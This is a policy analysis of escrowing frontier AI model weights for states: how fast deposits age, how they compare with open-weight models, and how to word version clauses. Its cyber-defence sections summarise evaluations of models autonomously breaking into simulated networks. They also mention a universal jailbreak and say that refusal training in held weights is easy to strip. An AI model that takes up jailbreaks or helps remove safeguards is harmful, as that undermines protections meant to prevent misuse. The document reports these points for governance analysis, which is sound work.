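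OpenAI's November releases show how quickly a deposited model can fall behind. GPT-6.2 Sol came out about ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, gave Sol 57 points on its own index, about the same as GPT-6 Astra, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表* (2026). Sol cost $1.01 per task, compared with $6.24 for GPT-6 Astra. This is one pair of models, and a company chooses its prices for many reasons, so the comparison isn't a sound basis for projecting a yearly rate. GPT-6.2 Astra, the direct successor to GPT-6 Astra, improved less. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that it scores better than its predecessor on two benchmarks at less than a third of the cost.

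In a cut-off, the state can't buy Sol. It has a fixed number of chips and a model that uses them inefficiently. If prices roughly follow the computing used, chips that serve 1,000 officials with GPT-6 Astra could serve about 6,000 with Sol. Epoch AI has argued that high running costs may not be a lasting burden because the cost of reaching a given ability falls so rapidly. That is true for customers who can switch models, but not for a state that has only one set of weights.

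A state short of chips would have gained more in November from a fresh copy of Sol than of the flagship, since Sol matches the best model of September on a fraction of the hardware. The supplier would also risk less by depositing a model that isn't its strongest. So the parties could reasonably refresh the smaller model every quarter and the flagship twice a year.

### Old facts and old holes

A model's knowledge is already out of date when the developer releases it. Claude Opus 5 came out in July 2026 with training data that ended in May, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. If that two-month gap is typical, the deposit's knowledge would be 3 to 6 months old on the quarterly schedule and 8 to 20 months old on the yearly one. Outdated knowledge is rarely a good reason by itself to replace a deposit, because a search tool can supply most missing facts.

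A deposit can fall behind quickly because its safeguards go unpatched. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of forbidden request. OpenAI says it then fixed the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute couldn't properly test the final version. A deposit of the tested version would have kept the vulnerability, while one made a month after release would have included whatever fix OpenAI had made by then, provided the package contained the surrounding safety systems.

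### What a state could download instead

A deposited model adds nothing once an open-weight model performs as well, because people can use the open-weight model without key holders. Epoch's table can be used to measure how far open-weight models trail the frontier. Each model's lag is the number of months between its release and the release of the first frontier model to score at least as high.

| Open model | Released | Score | First frontier model to match it | Lag |
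|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1, December 2024 | 1 month |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 7 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4 months |

The lag is uncertain even for one model. Epoch's 90% range for Kimi K3 allows a lag of about three to seven months. The lag also grows between releases, as a deposit's age does. The day before Kimi K3 came out, the best open model was GLM-5.2, and the frontier had reached its level eight months earlier.

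Others have reached similar figures. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* put the American lead over China at about seven months in April 2026. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), an article on an investment site, reports an estimate of 6.5 months by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Developers estimate smaller gaps for their own models. DeepSeek placed its V4 three to six months behind the frontier, while the method used in the table puts its V4-Pro model more than eight months behind.

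Let *L* be the open-weight lag in months. The deposit is better than the best open model while its age is less than *L*, which means for the first *L* − *d* months of each cycle of *T* months. The share of the time that the deposit leads is therefore

(*L* − *d*) / *T*,

counted as 0 if the result is negative and as 1 if it is more than 1. With an open-weight lag of four months, the shares for various schedules are in the first column below. The other two columns use seven and eleven months.

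| Replaced every (*T*) | Age when deposited (*d*) | *L* = 4 | *L* = 7 | *L* = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | never | 8% | 42% |
| 12 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 83% |
| 12 | 0 | 33% | 58% | 92% |
| 3 | 6 | never | 33% | always |
| 3 | 1 | always | always | always |

Yearly replacement gives the beneficiary little when open models lag the frontier by only a few months. At *L* = 4, even if the supplier deposited each model on the day of its release, an open model would be better than the deposit for eight months of every twelve. If the supplier insisted on a six-month delay, the deposit would never be better than the open model.

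"Always" in the bottom row describes a small lead. At *L* = 4 the deposit is three months ahead of open models just after a replacement and level with them just before the next one. The average lead is a month and a half, or less than two index points. If the supplier stopped replacing the deposit, a state holding a one-month-old model would stay ahead of open models for three months at most.

### Whether the free alternative is really available

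The deposit could be worth more than the formula suggests, partly because the index averages over very different kinds of work, and open models trail further in some of them. Heffernan reports that a joint American and British assessment found Kimi K3 well below the newest American models in cyber capabilities, so *L* is probably longer for a state that mainly wants to defend its networks.

Where the open models come from matters more. Ferrari (2026), in *The best AI you can own is Chinese*, writes that the strongest open-weight models since 2025 have come from Chinese developers. In July, the American company Thinking Machines released Inkling, which he describes as the strongest open model from a Western developer. Inkling scores 148.7 in Epoch's table, a level the frontier had reached eleven months earlier. A smaller version scores slightly higher and lags by about nine months. For a state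 that won't use Chinese models, the last column of the table is therefore more accurate, and even the slow schedule is better than the alternative some of the time.

Mistral, which Leicht suggests as a fallback, trails the frontier by much more than the six to nine months he gives for fast followers. Mistral Medium 3.5, released in April 2026, scores 142.5 on Epoch's index, a score OpenAI's o1 had reached sixteen months earlier. By the same arithmetic, a yearly deposit with a six-month delay would beat a model with that lag about 86% of the time.

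It is unclear how many states would refuse Chinese models. Ferrari points out that Western restrictions have mostly targeted DeepSeek's hosted app. Germany's data protection authority asked Apple and Google to remove it, Italy's regulator blocked it from processing Italian data, and Australia barred it from official devices. These measures address the transfer of data to servers in China, which doesn't happen when a government runs the downloaded model on its own machines, but doubts about the model itself remain. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's weights on its own servers in 2025 and found censorship and security weaknesses. Ferrari adds that people may tamper with weights as they copy and adapt them. A deposit that inspectors have checked against the live service has a much clearer history, though a state might also distrust an American developer's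 training choices.

Avoiding Chinese models entirely may also be harder than it looks. Thinking Machines has disclosed that some of Inkling's training used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Ferrari blames the leading Western developers, whose terms forbid others to train on their models' outputs, for pushing Western builders of open-weight models towards training on the outputs of Chinese models.

Open developers can also stop publishing. Alibaba kept its strongest Qwen models closed from late 2025, then returned to open weights in July 2026, days after President Xi Jinping urged countries to seize the opportunity of open-source AI. A policy that changed that quickly could change back. If every open developer stopped tomorrow, open models would fall another month behind the frontier each month, and after a year a deposit on almost any schedule would be well ahead of them. A beneficiary can guard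 against part of this risk at almost no cost by saving its own copies of open models now, since nobody can switch off a file it already holds. It would still need the hardware to run them, and Ferrari notes that Kimi K3 takes up well over a terabyte of memory even when compressed.

American policy affects the lag too. According to Heffernan, the Institute for Progress calculated that the American advantage in computing power would produce a lead of about 13 months if Chinese developers couldn't distil American models, and that distillation closes roughly half of that gap. If developers prevented distillation, *L* might approach 13, and the slowest schedule would be ahead 58% of the time. An agreement with effective rules against distillation would make its escrow more valuable.

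### Ageing under a halt

This section has so far assumed that the frontier keeps advancing while the beneficiary stands still. That assumption fits an agreement in which some states give up frontier AI and others continue building it, but some proposals would stop everyone from building it.

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence, track AI chips and check what people use them for. Current, safe applications of AI would stay available.

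Under these terms, a deposited model would hardly fall behind new ones in capability. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10²⁴. Both exceed the limit, yet both score about 25 points below GPT-6 Astra on Epoch's index. Any new model the agreement allowed would start far behind a deposited flagship.

A permitted model wouldn't stay that far behind forever. Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms and data to make models at the permitted scale more capable, potentially much more, by the time such an agreement takes effect. How quickly they catch up depends on how well the research restrictions work. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year (an invented rate), a permitted model would match DeepSeek-R1 after two years and a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP after almost seven. With effective restrictions, it would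 take much longer.

During a halt, the replacement interval *T* would lose most of its importance, because there would be few better models to deposit, but the delay *d* would become close to permanent. While the frontier is moving, a state that receives a six-month-old model starts 7 points behind and slips further back until the next replacement. If a halt began that day and the supplier's newest model stayed in service without ever reaching escrow, the state would remain 7 points behind for as long as the halt lasted, which Scher and colleagues think could be decades. A beneficiary negotiating such an agreement should care less about the replacement interval and insist that the supplier deposit its newest model on the day the halt begins.

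Open models would stop catching up as well, since their developers would face the same limit. The strongest open models from the first day would remain available, so the deposit would keep roughly the lead it had over them then.

The deposited model would still age in other ways. People would keep finding jailbreaks, and laws and prices would keep changing after the model's training data ended. The supplier would still have to provide repairs, though it could probably make many of them with training runs small enough to stay under the limit. The beneficiary would also run its copy on chips that the coalition monitors, so the coalition could interfere, which escrow was supposed to prevent.

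If the halt broke down, the deposit would start falling behind again, possibly faster than before, because developers would have years of new chips to use. The beneficiary would want the old replacement schedule to resume automatically, since a supplier that has just abandoned a halt is unlikely to agree to a new schedule.

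## Which uses tolerate an old model

People who would guarantee access to an old model often have different uses in mind from people who want only the frontier. Many governments haven't worked out which of their uses can make do with "good enough" AI and which need the frontier, according to *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance. The programme considers the distinction critical because whole national AI plans may depend on it.

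The memo draws on research by the programme and the Carnegie Endowment, and on a workshop they held on 17 June 2026, five days after Washington's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The participants came from universities, industry and civil society, so the memo records what experts think states want. In their view, few states hope to build everything themselves. Most want to manage their dependence on the United States and China, and to get AI that suits local languages and conditions. They will probably seek assured access to foreign models while building some capacity at home in case that access fails. Even a state that could meet most of its goals with good-enough AI may want frontier models for a few specialised purposes, which the memo doesn't list.

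Whether a use tolerates an old model depends largely on whether the model's value is affected by what other people are using. A patient who gets hospital instructions in her own language benefits just as much if a hospital abroad has a better translator, but a company bidding for a contract does worse if its rivals have a better model. A newer model might translate more accurately for the patient, but with the old one she is no worse off than she was last year.

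### Translation, health advice and administration

Translation may tolerate an old model best, because languages change slowly and nobody is working against the translator. Intelligence agencies are an exception, since the people they listen to may be hiding what they mean. LBC's *AI is 'unstoppable force' that the UK must harness for good* reports that Anne Keast-Butler, head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, said the agency was building frontier AI deeper into its operations, partly to translate foreign languages. She gave no figures for how much the newest models add.

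Patients seeking health advice aren't competing with each other, but mistakes can seriously harm them. GPT-4 already did well on a US medical licensing exam in 2023, but an exam is weak evidence of whether patients understand and follow the advice. A better test would give an old model and a new one to similar groups of patients and compare their health afterward. Data on which model people choose can't replace such a trial, because most patients can't tell good medical advice from advice that merely sounds good. If the newer model prevented many more errors, a health ministry would have a strong reason to want it, regardless of which models other countries had.

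Most administrative work also tolerates an old model. A model that could accurately summarise a clerk's letters last year still can. The exceptions are tasks where people try to outwit the office.

The available usage figures cover software developers and companies, and they favour the "good enough" view. ORF Middle East reports that Chinese models' share of the weekly text passing through OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models, rose from under 2% in October 2024 to over 45% by April 2026. US government testers put DeepSeek's V4, released that April, about eight months behind the American frontier, so many developers were choosing models that trailed the best. ORF Middle East concludes that Chinese open-weight models are already good enough for most business work.

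OpenRouter's coding rankings are limited evidence about which uses tolerate an old model. Two of the Chinese models at the top were free at the time, and cheap models attract bulk jobs, so their share of the text overstates their share of the value. A developer on OpenRouter can also send routine work to a cheap model and difficult work to an expensive one, which a state limited to its deposit can't do. And these were new models that trailed the frontier, so their popularity doesn't show that people stay with old ones. The #keep4o protests show that some people wanted to stay with an old model, but not that GPT-4o did the work as well as its successor.

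### Software and export industries

A software firm is much more exposed to its rivals' models than the furniture maker in the earlier example, because AI can do more of its work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that coding makes up 60% of a firm's costs and that a foreign rival's newer model does the coding for 30% less. The rival's total costs are then 18% lower, compared with about 2% for the furniture maker's competitor. A firm whose competitors are all local avoids this disadvantage, but an exporter faces it from the first day.

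OpenRouter's coding rankings suggest that programmers care a lot about price and will use a somewhat weaker model if it is cheap enough. That doesn't make an escrowed model much more useful, because an old flagship is weaker than the newest models and costs more to run than a recent small one. Comparing the output and sales of similar firms using models a year apart would measure the effect of an older model directly, but neither ORF Middle East nor the Stanford memo includes such a comparison.

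### Scientific research

Research is harder to classify. A laboratory that works out a protein's structure with an old model has the structure, whatever model others use. But scientists also compete to publish first, and companies to patent first, so a laboratory with a weaker model may find that someone else already has the result. A few months' delay may mean that a scientist misses a prize but, as Leicht concedes for new materials, it often makes little practical difference.

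Researchers also have reason to prefer a fixed copy, because other people need to be able to repeat their work. An experiment that relied on a hosted model may be impossible to repeat once the developer changes or retires the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), counts this stability among the benefits of open weights and notes that some safety research requires access to the weights. A released deposit would have the same advantages.

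Some scientists with live access were already getting answers from an older model, because Fable 5 also fell back to Opus 4.8 for risky biology and chemistry questions (Stimson Center, *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, 2026). A state with Opus 4.8 in escrow would have lost nothing on those questions if its access had been cut off. Stimson Center also reports that scientists are adopting open models to speed up discovery, but it does not measure how much they gain or how much more they would gain from a frontier model.

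### Cyber defence

In cyber defence, a model's value depends directly on what the attacker has. AISI has used simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges, to measure how quickly the attacking side improves.

The best documented, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines on four subnetworks. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected database. The route takes 32 steps, including stealing passwords and moving from machine to machine, which AISI groups into nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). The model has standard hacking tools, chooses each action after reading the result of the last, and can use up to 100 million tokens. AISI's blog posts estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours, while the underlying paper, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*,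 gives 14.

With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. With 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 16. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, finishing in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

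With only ten attempts per model, two equally capable models would differ by three or more finishes in roughly a quarter of comparisons, so the improvement from 3 to 6 could be chance. The progress since Opus 4.6 is clearer, but more computing power can make up for part of it. Opus 4.6 completed about six more steps when AISI gave it ten times as many tokens, and Mythos Preview completed about six more than that at the larger budget. A defender with the older model could therefore make up about two months of progress by using ten times as many tokens, if it had the chips.

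The Last Ones has no human defenders or defensive software, and it doesn't penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore wouldn't say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. It has no planted route, and the model has to take control of the research domain. The machines belong to three separate domains, a dedicated workstation handles administration, and software on each machine watches for attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models solved the range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in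 11 out of 11. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, compared with 42.6 for GPT-6 Astra, which leaves defenders less time to react.

GPT-5.6 Sol reached its first customers only about ten weeks before GPT-6 Astra came out. The security company Irregular compared the same two models in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, partly on real software and hardware:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
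| Zero Energy, completed runs | never solved | 11 of 11 |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | none | none |
| CyScenarioBench (full attack sequences) | 27% | 59% |

Zero Energy makes the gap look larger because a model either takes over the domain or fails. But success rates that at least double in ten weeks are a problem even if the deposited model is replaced every quarter. A supplier that deposited GPT-5.6 Sol in late July, a month after release, would have replaced it in late October. A state cut off in the seven weeks before that replacement would have been left with a model that can't solve Zero Energy, while the newest model always solves it.

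Other successive models differ much less. When Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it found that GPT-5.5 had also identified the most severe flaws (*Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*). A state with GPT-5.5 in escrow would have lost little by not having GPT-5.6 Sol.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats about the Zero Energy result. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. No human team was watching the network. One Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and a router misconfiguration gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But AISI also thinks that better tools, a larger budget or a human helper could have improved the models' results.

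### Is a defender with an older model exposed?

These tests measure attack. A defender uses a model to find the flaws in its own network first, and then has to fix them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attacker's new model can find 200 flaws in a network, that the defender's older model finds 120 of them, and that the staff can fix 60 before the attack. A newer model would find the other 80, but the staff would still fix only 60. The number fixed is

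min(flaws found, flaws the staff can repair),

so the age of the model makes no difference to that number until the staff can repair more than 120. A newer model might still help them choose which 60 to fix, and the choice matters, because an attacker may need only one way in.

Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned in October 2025 that AI would reveal more weaknesses than organisations could sort and repair, according to The Independent's *AI will 'pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit'*.

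AISI spent two weeks testing a copy of its own research platform for security flaws (*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*). Pointing a model at the source code was the easiest method to set up, but it produced so many exaggerated reports that it took the most human time, much of it from the most experienced engineers. Every model AISI used found something worth fixing, and AISI believes that any recent language model is likely to help defenders. But it doesn't define "recent", and it credits the discovery of the most elaborate attack, a chain of five steps, to a model with strong cyber capabilities, so an older model might have missed it.

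Most attackers don't need anything so elaborate. In the NCSC's latest annual report, 88% of incidents at large organisations began with flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or flaws in remote services (ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*). Several remedies don't depend on having a good model. Passkeys make a stolen password useless. The NCSC's Early Warning service, which told 8,500 organisations that attackers might already be inside their systems, depends mainly on good information. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to repair flaws within hours, take systems offline if they can't be patched or monitored, and rehearse their response to an attack. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, acknowledged that none of this advice was new (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies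 Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*).

This is a good argument for the typical organisation, which has plenty of basic work left to do, but a weaker one for a network that has already done it. Zero Energy follows much of the standard advice, and both Astra models still got in. Human defenders might have stopped them, but AISI hasn't tested that. The annual report covers the year to August 2026, before GPT-6 Astra came out, so attacks may look different next year.

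The newest model isn't always the most useful to a defender, because its safeguards may block the work. In August, OpenAI gave vetted defenders a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol when many of them were running into high refusal rates (Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026)). A state that held an older model's weights could remove most refusals itself, since refusal training is often easy to reverse, according to AISI. The supplier fears this kind of change, even though it would help the state's defenders.

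### One state, one deposit, twelve months on

Suppose a state's escrowed model is Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025, and the state loses all live access in early December 2026. The escrow holders release the model, and the state has enough chips to run it.

The tax office keeps most of the help it got from AI. The old model can still sort letters, answer routine questions in several languages and draft replies, and it can look up this year's rates and rules in the office's own documents. But the office has probably moved its software to newer models during the year, so it has to test everything again with the old one. It could have done much of this testing in advance by regularly running its tests on the live version of Opus 4.5 while Anthropic still offered it. The office loses any tasks it added because a newer model could do them, such as following a company's payments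 through dozens of subsidiaries. It also falls behind tax advisers abroad who still have the newest models.

For a benefits office, an attack on its network is a bigger worry than how well an old model handles its letters. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that an AI-powered hack took down some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions for days. Even if an old model reads benefit claims perfectly well, it is no use while the system that holds them is offline.

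The software firms gain little from the deposit, even if the agreement lets private companies use it. Kimi K3 scores slightly higher on Epoch's index than a typical year-old frontier model, so most firms would download Kimi K3 instead. The deposit mainly helps firms whose customers won't accept Chinese models, and the exporters among them still face rivals with models a year newer.

The national cyber centre can go on using Opus 4.5 to read logs, analyse malicious software, review code and draft warnings. It can't use the model to find out how a hardened network would stand up to the newest attackers. The deposit doesn't give it an advantage over criminals, because the open-weight GLM-5.2, which anyone could download from June 2026, gets as far as Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones. Haigh expects open models with abilities like Astra's during 2027, and both the centre and its attackers could download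 those.

The centre would therefore do better to spend its money on faster repairs and on people to watch the most important networks, and to use the best open models it is willing to trust. It would still want the newest model for a small team of specialists, whereas the tax office needs a dependable one for thousands of staff. The state could negotiate separately for an ordinary deposit for the tax office and a much more recent one, or guaranteed live access, for the cyber centre. The supplier's government would probably resist the cyber centre's request, because a model that can test a hardened network can also be used to break into one.

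## Which version a promise binds

A tax office that wants a dependable model and a cyber centre that wants a recent one need different promises. The agreement's version clause must specify which model each of them gets. The five clauses below are invented for comparison, but the products that complicate them are real.

| Clause | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Named version | "Claude Opus 4.6" |
| Latest release | "the supplier's latest publicly released model" |
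| Generation before | "the generation before the latest publicly released model" |
| Set distance | "a model no more than 7 points below the best score on Epoch's index" |
| Parity | "whatever model the supplier's own citizens [or government] receive" |

### Names and generations

Under a named-version clause, the supplier deposits one checkpoint and never has to replace it. Inspectors can easily check compliance by recording the file's hash when the parties sign and confirming later that it still matches.

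The name has to identify a single file, though, and developers' names often don't. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, its list of current and retired models, includes two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June and October 2024, distinguished only by the date in their technical identifiers. Anthropic has also written about retiring a "Claude Sonnet 3.6", a name that isn't on the list and seems to mean the October version. A supplier that had promised "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" could deposit the older version without breaking its promise. The agreement should include the file's hash as well as the name.

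A promise that names a family of models can cover newer ones, but the developer may drop the family name. OpenAI promised Los Alamos a model from its o-series, but its flagship models since August 2025 have had GPT names. Read literally, the promise doesn't cover any of them.

A promise of access to a named version can lose most of its value without any trickery by the supplier, because frontier models keep improving. It suits the tax office, which has tested its software on one model, much better than it suits the cyber centre.

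A latest-release clause avoids this by updating what the supplier owes at each launch. Compliance is still fairly easy to check, because launches are public and inspectors can compare the deposit with the live service. The harder task is defining "latest", "public" and "release".

A supplier's latest model may not be its best. Anthropic lists the earliest possible retirement date for a current model as a year after its release, which dates Sonnet 4.6 to 17 February 2026. That was twelve days after Opus 4.6, which belongs to the company's larger and more expensive line. Sonnet 5 came out three weeks after the stronger Fable 5. A supplier that promised to deposit its latest model could deposit the Sonnet model each time and comply. Promising the "most capable" model instead fixes this, but then the parties need a way to measure capability.

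A clause tied to public release excludes models that a developer offers only to selected partners. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 only to vetted organisations, so such a clause would have missed all three. It also excludes models that a company uses only in-house for its own research, perhaps for months. The parties could extend the clause to models in "significant internal use", a phrase Anthropic uses in another promise, but they would have to define "significant". The beneficiary would also have no good way to learn that such a model existed.

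It is also unclear whether a withdrawn model still counts as a release. Fable 5 was on sale for three days before the June order and came back on 1 July. While it was off sale, a supplier could have argued that its latest release was Opus 4.8, since that was the newest model anyone could buy. A promise of a planned model, such as "the next Opus", is weaker still, because the developer might cancel it or give it another name.

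Software escrow has a similar weakness. Escrow London's *SaaS Escrow Single Beneficiary Agreement Template* (2021) requires the vendor to deposit new releases only of the "Product", defined as the listed technology and any updates licensed to the customer. A vendor that sold its next version as a separate product would not have to deposit it. Fable 5 was released under a new name while the Opus line continued, so Anthropic could plausibly have called it a new product rather than an update to Opus.

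A clause that promises the generation before the latest release should be easier for a supplier's government to accept, because the newest model stays out of escrow, and the older model should be good enough for most offices. But "generation" has no settled meaning. If it means the previous release in the same line, the deposit would trail by about six to ten weeks, going by the gaps between Opus releases in 2026. If it means the previous whole number, the lag could be fourteen months, the time between Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 5 in July 2026. Fable 5 has no earlier model of the same name. Its predecessor could be Opus 4.8, which was twelve days older, or Mythos Preview, which was never on general sale.

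The parties could promise the most capable model that has been on general sale for at least 90 days. The supplier could still delay a launch, but it couldn't gain anything by renumbering its models.

### One model, two names

Fable 5 differs from Mythos 5 in its safeguards, which send flagged requests, including suspected distillation attempts, to Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, more than 95% of Fable sessions at launch never switched to Opus, and in those sessions Fable performed effectively the same as Mythos. In cyber tests with the switch to Opus turned off, its classifiers kept Fable from making any progress.

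Fable 5 therefore consists of two models and a set of classifiers, and a promise of "Fable 5" could leave the beneficiary with something less restricted or more restricted than the live service. If the supplier deposits only the weights, the beneficiary gets something close to Mythos 5, which Anthropic reserves for vetted organisations. The supplier could object that it never released the model in that form, and offer Opus 4.8 as the latest model it can safely deposit. Or it could deposit the weights and classifiers without Opus 4.8, and the released copy would refuse requests that the live service answers.

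Comparing hashes of the weight files wouldn't show which product had been deposited, because two products can share the same weights. Inspectors would have to send the deposited copy requests that the classifiers are supposed to catch, and check whether it responds as the live service does. The clause should cover the weights, the classifiers and every other model to which the product sends requests. For Fable 5, the deposit would have to include two models.

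Safeguards also affect test results. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Fable 5 at 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult general test, but the model refused or fell back on 9% of the tasks. The score measures the whole product, and the weights alone might do better or worse.

### Distance from the frontier

Of the five clauses, only the set-distance clause directly guarantees a level of ability. The supplier can deposit any model, whatever its internal name or number, as long as it stays within an agreed distance of the best one available.

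The distance has to be measured on something, and a single benchmark wears out quickly. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI, is a good example. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.8*, a page that compares models, gives these results on the current version of the test:

| Model | Released (2026) | Epoch index | FrontierMath Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's model | 19 February | 156 | 27% |
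| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 157 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 160 | 56% |
| OpenAI's model | 23 April | 163 | 78% |
| Best score to date | | | 100% |

Epoch AI describes the relationship between a model's index score and its expected result on a benchmark with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped. A steep curve means that the benchmark will saturate quickly. If *x* is the index score, the four models in the table lie close to

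share solved = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.34(*x* − 159.3))).

On this curve, a model goes from solving 10% of the problems to solving 90% over about 13 index points. The frontier advances 14 points a year, so it gains that much in about eleven months. This estimate is rough because it rests on four models with rounded scores, but it suggests that the test can distinguish leading models from one another for about a year.

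Once the deposited model scores 100% on the test, no newer model can beat it there, so the clause never requires the supplier to replace it, however much better newer models become at everything else. The clause also fails while every model scores close to zero, because an old deposit then looks as good as the newest model.

An index of many benchmarks lasts longer than a single benchmark because its managers can add harder tests as the old ones saturate. But the managers then decide what an international agreement requires, and old scores can move by a few points when Epoch refits its index. The parties would therefore need to rescore the deposited model and its competitors on the same day, using the same edition of the index.

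The margin of error is also large compared with any gap worth promising. If the agreement allowed a gap of up to 7 points, Opus 4.7 would have passed in May, when it was 6 points behind OpenAI's April model. But if each score could be off by about 3 points either way, the true gap could plausibly have been anywhere from 2 to 10. Unless the agreement says that the published scores count despite the margin of error, the parties will argue about statistics each time.

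A tighter limit can also make compliance impossible. With a 5-point limit, a deposit would have needed a score of at least 158 once OpenAI's model came out on 23 April, but Anthropic's best model on general sale, Opus 4.7, had 157. Given 30 days to comply, Anthropic would have had until 23 May, five days before Opus 4.8 came out. Unless it deposited a Mythos model, it would have broken the agreement because of a competitor's release. A more sensible clause would measure the distance from the supplier's own best model, although the beneficiary would then bear the risk that its supplier fell behind.

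A supplier that wanted to do the minimum could deposit a model that does well on the index's tests but worse on ordinary work. It could also have the deposit tested with far more computing power than the beneficiary can afford. The clause should fix how much computing power the tests use, and the cyber centre should ask for a separate limit based on cyber tests.

### Whatever the supplier's own people receive

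A parity clause needs no benchmark, because the supplier's obligation changes whenever its own people get something new. For models on general sale, anyone with an American account can check whether the supplier is complying. The clause's weak points are the words "citizens" and "government".

As Leicht noted, the June order was compatible with parity because Americans lost Fable 5 too. A supplier's government can always meet a parity clause by taking a model away from everyone, but its own companies then lose access as well. The main strength of parity is that using this loophole does much more harm at home than renaming a product would.

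The way access was restored shows an easier loophole. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a second letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners, including their foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but exempted no one from the requirement for Fable 5. About 100 organisations regained access to Mythos 5, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). For the next few days, a foreign engineer at an approved American company could use Mythos 5, the more sensitive product, while ordinary Americans couldn't use either.

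A promise of whatever American citizens receive would have delivered neither model during those days, but one tied to what the government receives would have covered Mythos 5. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) reports that government agencies were among the first allowed to use it.

Parity with the government is hard to check because agencies don't have to publish which models they run, least of all on classified machines. A government could also have a contractor use the model on its behalf and say that it had received nothing. No government is likely to promise a foreign state everything its own intelligence services use.

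For the cyber centre, parity with a narrower group might be easier to get. The organisations that regained Mythos 5 on 26 June operate and defend critical infrastructure, and the beneficiary also has power companies and hospitals. A clause that gave them whatever their American counterparts receive would have given them access that day. The two governments would still have to agree on who counts as a counterpart, and Washington would probably insist on vetting the organisations.

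### What companies have promised

Microsoft has the best-known long-term claim on another company's models. Under the current terms, which OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property "for models and products through 2032", but it is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's products will also ship first on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, unless Microsoft can't support what the products need and chooses not to.

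The licence names no version, so it can cover models that didn't exist when the companies signed. That would suit a beneficiary, and a fixed end date is easy to check. But the announcement is a short summary of the contract and doesn't specify when OpenAI must hand over a new model, whether the licence covers models that OpenAI uses only internally, or what happens if the government objects. Microsoft is also a major shareholder in OpenAI, which gives it influence that a foreign state wouldn't have.

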